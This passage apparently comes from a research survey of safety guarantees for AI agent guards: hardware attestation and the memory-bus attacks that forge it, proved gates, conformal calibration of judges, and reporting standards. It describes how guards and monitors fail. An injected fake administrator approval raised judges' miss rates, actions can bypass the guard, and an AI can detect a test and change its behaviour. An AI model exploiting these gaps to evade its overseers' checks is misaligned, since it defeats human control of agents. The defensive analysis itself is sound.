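| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's firmware | SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 processors |
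| BadFuse | May 2026 | Software access only | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the software | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

The physical attacks place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The preprint *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Fixing this would require changing the processor, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for such changes is not realistic as of 2026.

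Some of these attacks only expose secrets, such as the developer's private agent, but others undermine the proof itself. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use WireTap and Battering RAM against SGX attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign a document for any measurement, including the measurement of a guard that never ran. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop's discoverers also forged attestations on TDX.

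Two of the attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. Fabricked let researchers at ETH Zurich forge attestation reports, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, which extracts the secret behind the processor's attestation keys. AMD ties these keys to the firmware version so that a report can show the firmware is up to date, and BadFuse defeats this safeguard on Milan processors.

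AMD and Intel treat software and physical attacks differently. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned updates against Fabricked. For TEE.fail, AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope, and both companies responded to DDRop in the same way. AMD has made an exception before, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers updates as an additional layer of defence against another attack that needs physical access.

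Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the very threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection holds for Proof-of-Guardrail if the developer owns the server, because the person whose honesty is in question can then open the machine. An attestation from such a server can still catch a careless developer, but it is weak evidence if the developer is determined to cheat.

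A developer who rents the server from a cloud provider would normally need help from somebody inside the data centre to carry out the attacks in the table. Jin and colleagues chose this arrangement, and they use Nitro Enclaves, which those attacks do not target. Amazon's software measures the enclave and Amazon's certificate authority signs the result. The user therefore has to trust Amazon, and Jin and colleagues state this assumption.

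Users may not be able to tell which of these situations they are in, because an attestation identifies the software but doesn't necessarily show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The attack doesn't change a response whose hash the user has checked, but it could expose the invoices and account numbers that a company sends to an assistant it believes is in a protected enclave.

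*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for, so that a user can reject attestations from machines that no organisation has endorsed. The payments company would then also have to trust that organisation to keep the vendor away from the server.

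## Which failures does each guarantee leave open, and can they be combined?

An attestation can prove that a guard ran even if the guard enforces the wrong rule, and a proof that a gate enforces the right rule doesn't show that anybody switched the gate on. Combining guarantees can close some of these gaps, but not all.

The comparison below includes the conformal certificate, a statistical guarantee for judges. People label examples of violations, and a formula sets the judge's threshold so that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share of similar violations. In their strongest defensible form, the six guarantees claim the following:

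- **Behaviour certificate:** the agent does only what the signed list permits.
- **FSM conformance:** the run matches the rule's pattern of events.
- **Proved gate:** no call that breaks the formal policy gets through.
- **PAC-correctness:** the estimated probability that the agent stays safe is within a stated error of the true one.
- **Conformal certificate:** on average, at most a stated share of sessions contain a violation.
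- **Attestation:** this program produced this response from this input.

In the table, "covered" means the failure cannot arise or the guarantee limits the resulting harm. "Assumed away" means the guarantee holds only if the failure does not occur. "Not addressed" means the guarantee still holds when the failure occurs, but harm can follow.

| Failure | Behaviour certificate | FSM conformance | Proved gate | PAC-correctness | Conformal certificate | Attestation |
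|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy omits a case | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| An event goes unreported | Covered | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Covered | Not addressed |
| An action bypasses the guard | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Assumed away | Not addressed |
| A predicate is judged wrongly | Covered | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Covered | Not addressed |
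| The model of the agent drops relevant history | Covered | Covered | Covered | Assumed away | Covered | Not addressed |
| Deployment differs from the sampled data | Covered | Covered | Covered | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed |
| Somebody altered the guard or never ran it | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Not addressed | Assumed away | Covered |

The behaviour certificate does better than the proved gate on a count of table cells only because it attempts to guarantee less. Its permission list checks each action separately, using only names, paths and parameters, so missing events and misjudged texts cannot affect its checks. But the list cannot express any of the company's three rules exactly.

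FSM conformance covers the failures in its column only by detecting violations. If the guard is a monitor, the money may already be gone.

The proved gate assumes complete records. Under Rule 1, a missing approval only makes the gate refuse a legitimate transfer. A missing record of an earlier payment is more dangerous, because the gate might then let the assistant pay the same order twice. LeanGuard explicitly assumes that the formal policy matches the written one. The table still lists this match as "not addressed", because LeanGuard's theorem about the formal policy remains true even if that policy omits a rule from the written one.

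A PAC-correct estimate describes how the agent behaves without intervention. It stays accurate if the guard is off, but then nothing acts on the estimate.

When events go unreported, the judge receives an incomplete trace and makes more mistakes. The conformal certificate accounts for these mistakes only if events go missing from the calibration examples in the same way as they do later.

### An attested, machine-checked gate for Rule 1

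Suppose the company has a gate for Rule 1 with a machine-checked proof, and the vendor runs it in an enclave. The company also encrypts the bank credentials so that only a program with the right measurement can decrypt them. The agent can stay outside the enclave because the gate already treats its requests as untrusted. Keeping it there avoids a weakness that Jin and colleagues describe in their design, where a private agent inside the enclave might bypass the guard.

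The proof concerns source code, while the attestation concerns a hash of a compiled image. To connect them, somebody has to rebuild the image from the proved source and get the same hash. The attestation then shows that the proved gate is the one running, and the proof replaces reading the attested program's decision code by hand.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that users of an online AI product cannot know whether a proof they receive matches the system they are using. Attestation partly addresses this problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on verified AI, Ammann treats the problem as open and lists confidential computing, which uses TEEs, among the relevant fields.

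The exact joint claim is: "The program with measurement m handled this request. On every sequence of requests, including those an attacker writes, this program sends the bank a transfer above $10,000 only if its records contain an unused approval for that order." Several assumptions remain:

- The formal rule expresses what the company wants. The gate would still allow five transfers of $8,000 for one delivery.
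- Only managers can create approvals. If managers sign the order number, payee and amount, and the gate checks the signature, the company only has to keep the managers' keys safe.
- The bank accepts the assistant's transfers only with the protected credentials.
- The record of used approvals is up to date. Whoever controls the server might restart the enclave with an older copy, in which a used approval looks unused. The bank could prevent a double payment by refusing a second transfer with the same order number.
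- The compiler, the proof checker, the hardware and the cloud provider are trustworthy.

The combination works less well if the proof covers only a model of the software. *Containment Verification* (2026), a preprint on proving safety properties of agent software, states that its theorem is about a state machine, not the running Python code. An attestation could show that the Python code ran, but not that the code behaves like the state machine.

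### A calibrated judge for Rule 3

For Rule 3, the gate blocks every message to an unapproved recipient if the judge flags personal data in it. Ray sets the judge's threshold with an existing method called conformal risk control. Applied to the payments assistant, it takes three steps:

1. People collect n messages that break Rule 3, and the judge scores each one.
2. The company chooses δ, the acceptable share of sessions with a violation, and H, the maximum number of messages per session. The chance of at least one miss in a session is at most the sum of the chances for each message, so the judge may miss at most α = δ/H of violating messages.
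3. The company picks the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of examples that the judge misses at that threshold.

With δ = 5% and H = 20, α is 0.25%. Even if the judge misses none of the examples, the company needs n ≥ 399 labelled violations. With exactly 399, the gate must catch all of them, so one payslip with an unusually low score lowers the threshold to that score. The gate then blocks every harmless message that goes to an unapproved recipient and scores at least that high.

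The company could calibrate on whole sessions instead, which removes the division by H. For δ = 5%, 19 sessions without a miss would be enough, but future sessions as a whole would then have to resemble the calibration sessions.

The combined guarantee is that at most 5% of sessions contain a message that breaks Rule 3, averaged over future sessions and over the choice of calibration examples. It requires that people labelled the examples correctly, that the list of approved recipients is right, that every message passes through the gate, and that no session exceeds H messages. Old and new violations must also be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Because the 5% is an average, an unlucky set of examples can produce a worse threshold, and the judge may miss far more violations in some kinds of message than in others.

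Ray tested calibration with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. With a target of 5%, every judge's threshold was so low that the gate blocked everything. This probably happened because calibration used half of the data at a time, or about 17 attack goals, and the formula needs at least 19. With a target of 10%, a gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions, so the certificate can hold even when the gate is nearly useless.

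An attacker breaks exchangeability by writing messages that the judge is likely to misread. If an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the bound becomes

expected share of unsafe sessions ≤ δ + Hη.

With H = 20, an increase of five percentage points adds 100 percentage points to the bound and makes it worthless. The company could calibrate to the stricter target δ/H − η, but in this example that works only if η is below 0.25 percentage points. Ray added a 16-token text that claimed an administrator's approval, and the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. This experiment used one fixed threshold, so it does not measure η, but it suggests that the company would struggle to show that η is small enough.

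Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 949 runs of a small agent, 45 attacks succeeded without a gate and four succeeded with a gate controlled by a 3-billion-parameter judge. But this gate blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, while five others succeeded only with the gate on. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only with it on. Ray proves that runs without a gate cannot, in general, reveal such effects, because two agents can behave identically until a gate blocks them.

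The company could also put this gate in an enclave. But if an outside service runs the judge and replaces the model, every attestation will still pass its checks even though the threshold was set for the old judge.

### The right policy and complete mediation

No guarantee in the table, alone or in either combination, covers a missing rule or an action that bypasses the guard. Proofs may even shift more of the risk to the policy. Ammann writes that as verification improves, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine those most carefully.

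A verifier may accept a specification that protects nothing. *Containment Verification* reports a test in which a specification passed the verifier and three further checks but did not monitor the actions that mattered for safety. The preprint proposes also checking that every safety condition can apply in some reachable situation. This would catch a rule about transfers "above $10,000 and below $1,000", but not a missing rule against split payments.

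The company can look for missing rules by having people compare a sample of the actions the gate allowed with the English policy. They should not compare them with the formal rules, because they would then miss the same cases the gate missed.

Complete mediation partly depends on closing routes around the guard, such as those that Toyoda and colleagues found. *Containment Verification* recommends that users add sandboxing, which confines the software to a restricted environment, and limit what each component can do. The company can also check payments independently of the guard, because the bank statement lists every transfer, whichever route it took. A transfer that appears on the statement but not in the gate's log reveals a bypass, although only after the money has moved. The company has no equivalent record of messages with personal data.

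### Can anyone validate a model of the world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader case for formal guarantees. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does not.

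Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers may miss failures, attackers search for inputs that nobody tested, and an AI system might detect a test and change its behavior. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

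The gate for Rule 1 needs almost no world model, because its guarantee holds for every sequence of requests. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify a system's outputs but not their consequences. The gate can guarantee that a large transfer had an approval, but not that the supplier was honest. The dispute over guarantees that do cover consequences is harder to resolve.

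Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. For example, he thinks proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life. He also cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to exclude certain software failures but proved nothing about the landing itself. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biological modelling to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work.

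Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection to world models and gave three replies:

- **A model can include its own uncertainty.** If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- **Dangerous AI implies good models.** An AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must itself be able to predict the world well.
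- **Every safety method makes assumptions about the world.** A world model at least states them openly.

The reply about uncertainty is correct, but somebody has to establish ε, presumably from observations, which brings back the problem of testing. The guarantee also weakens quickly, to only about 37% with ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps. The reply about dangerous AI shows that accurate prediction is possible, but not that people could extract the AI's knowledge and check it. The point about assumptions is the most convincing of the three. It supports writing models down, but doesn't show that the resulting guarantees would be strong.

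Other replies narrow the claim. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the actual one, which includes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated human. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also replied there that engineers can design new systems for verification and so don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He wants infrastructure that withstands attacks by AI.

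Another commenter there accepted this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that its harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a model of that database and every other system the program might contact. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. A proof can settle whether Rule 1 holds because the rule covers only what the gate sends. Proving that "the assistant never harms a supplier" would require a model of the rest of the world, and nobody has shown how to validate one.

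Later evidence mostly supports the critics on modelling and the proponents on software. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on writing world models of games. Of the 135 world models they wrote, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. These were first attempts without revision, though games are also far simpler to model than a company's suppliers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction and describes suitable world models as challenging to construct. For software, Ammann cites an American defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

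The programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British research funding agency, has also moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he names a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as his leading candidate for a demonstration. He attributes the change to unexpectedly fast AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. Ammann adds that the original plan, an international consensus to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", has become less likely to succeed in time.

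### What should a guard's developers report?

Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty of evidence, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Better reporting would at least let readers see what a claim rests on. Ray's minimum reporting standard has four items, which are the columns of the table below. The operating point means the judge's target rates of missed violations and false blocks, and a general score of the judge's quality can't replace these rates. Developers should also do paired runs, with and without the guard, to show how blocking changes the agent's behaviour.

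The main systems discussed so far meet these items to different degrees. "Not needed" applies to gates whose decisions involve no judge.

| Guard | Policy and trusted data | Operating point | Runs with the guard on | Calibration and attack margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2AS | Partly | No | No | No |
| MI9 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Agent-C | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| LeanGuard | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
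| ProbGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Ray's test gates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

MI9 reports a detection rate but not the usual false-alarm rate. ProbGuard states that future tasks must resemble the training tasks, but it allows no margin for attackers. Jin and colleagues give their classifiers' error rates but do not measure how far a developer who studied the guard could raise them. No guard in the table that relies on a judge or a statistical estimate, including Ray's, has a verified margin against attack.

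The four items also omit the two assumptions that no guarantee in the failure table covers. A developer could meet the whole standard without reporting which routes bypass the guard or whether anyone compared the formal policy with the written one. Toyoda and colleagues' tests and the audit of LeanGuard's runs show that developers can measure both, and a useful report would include the results.
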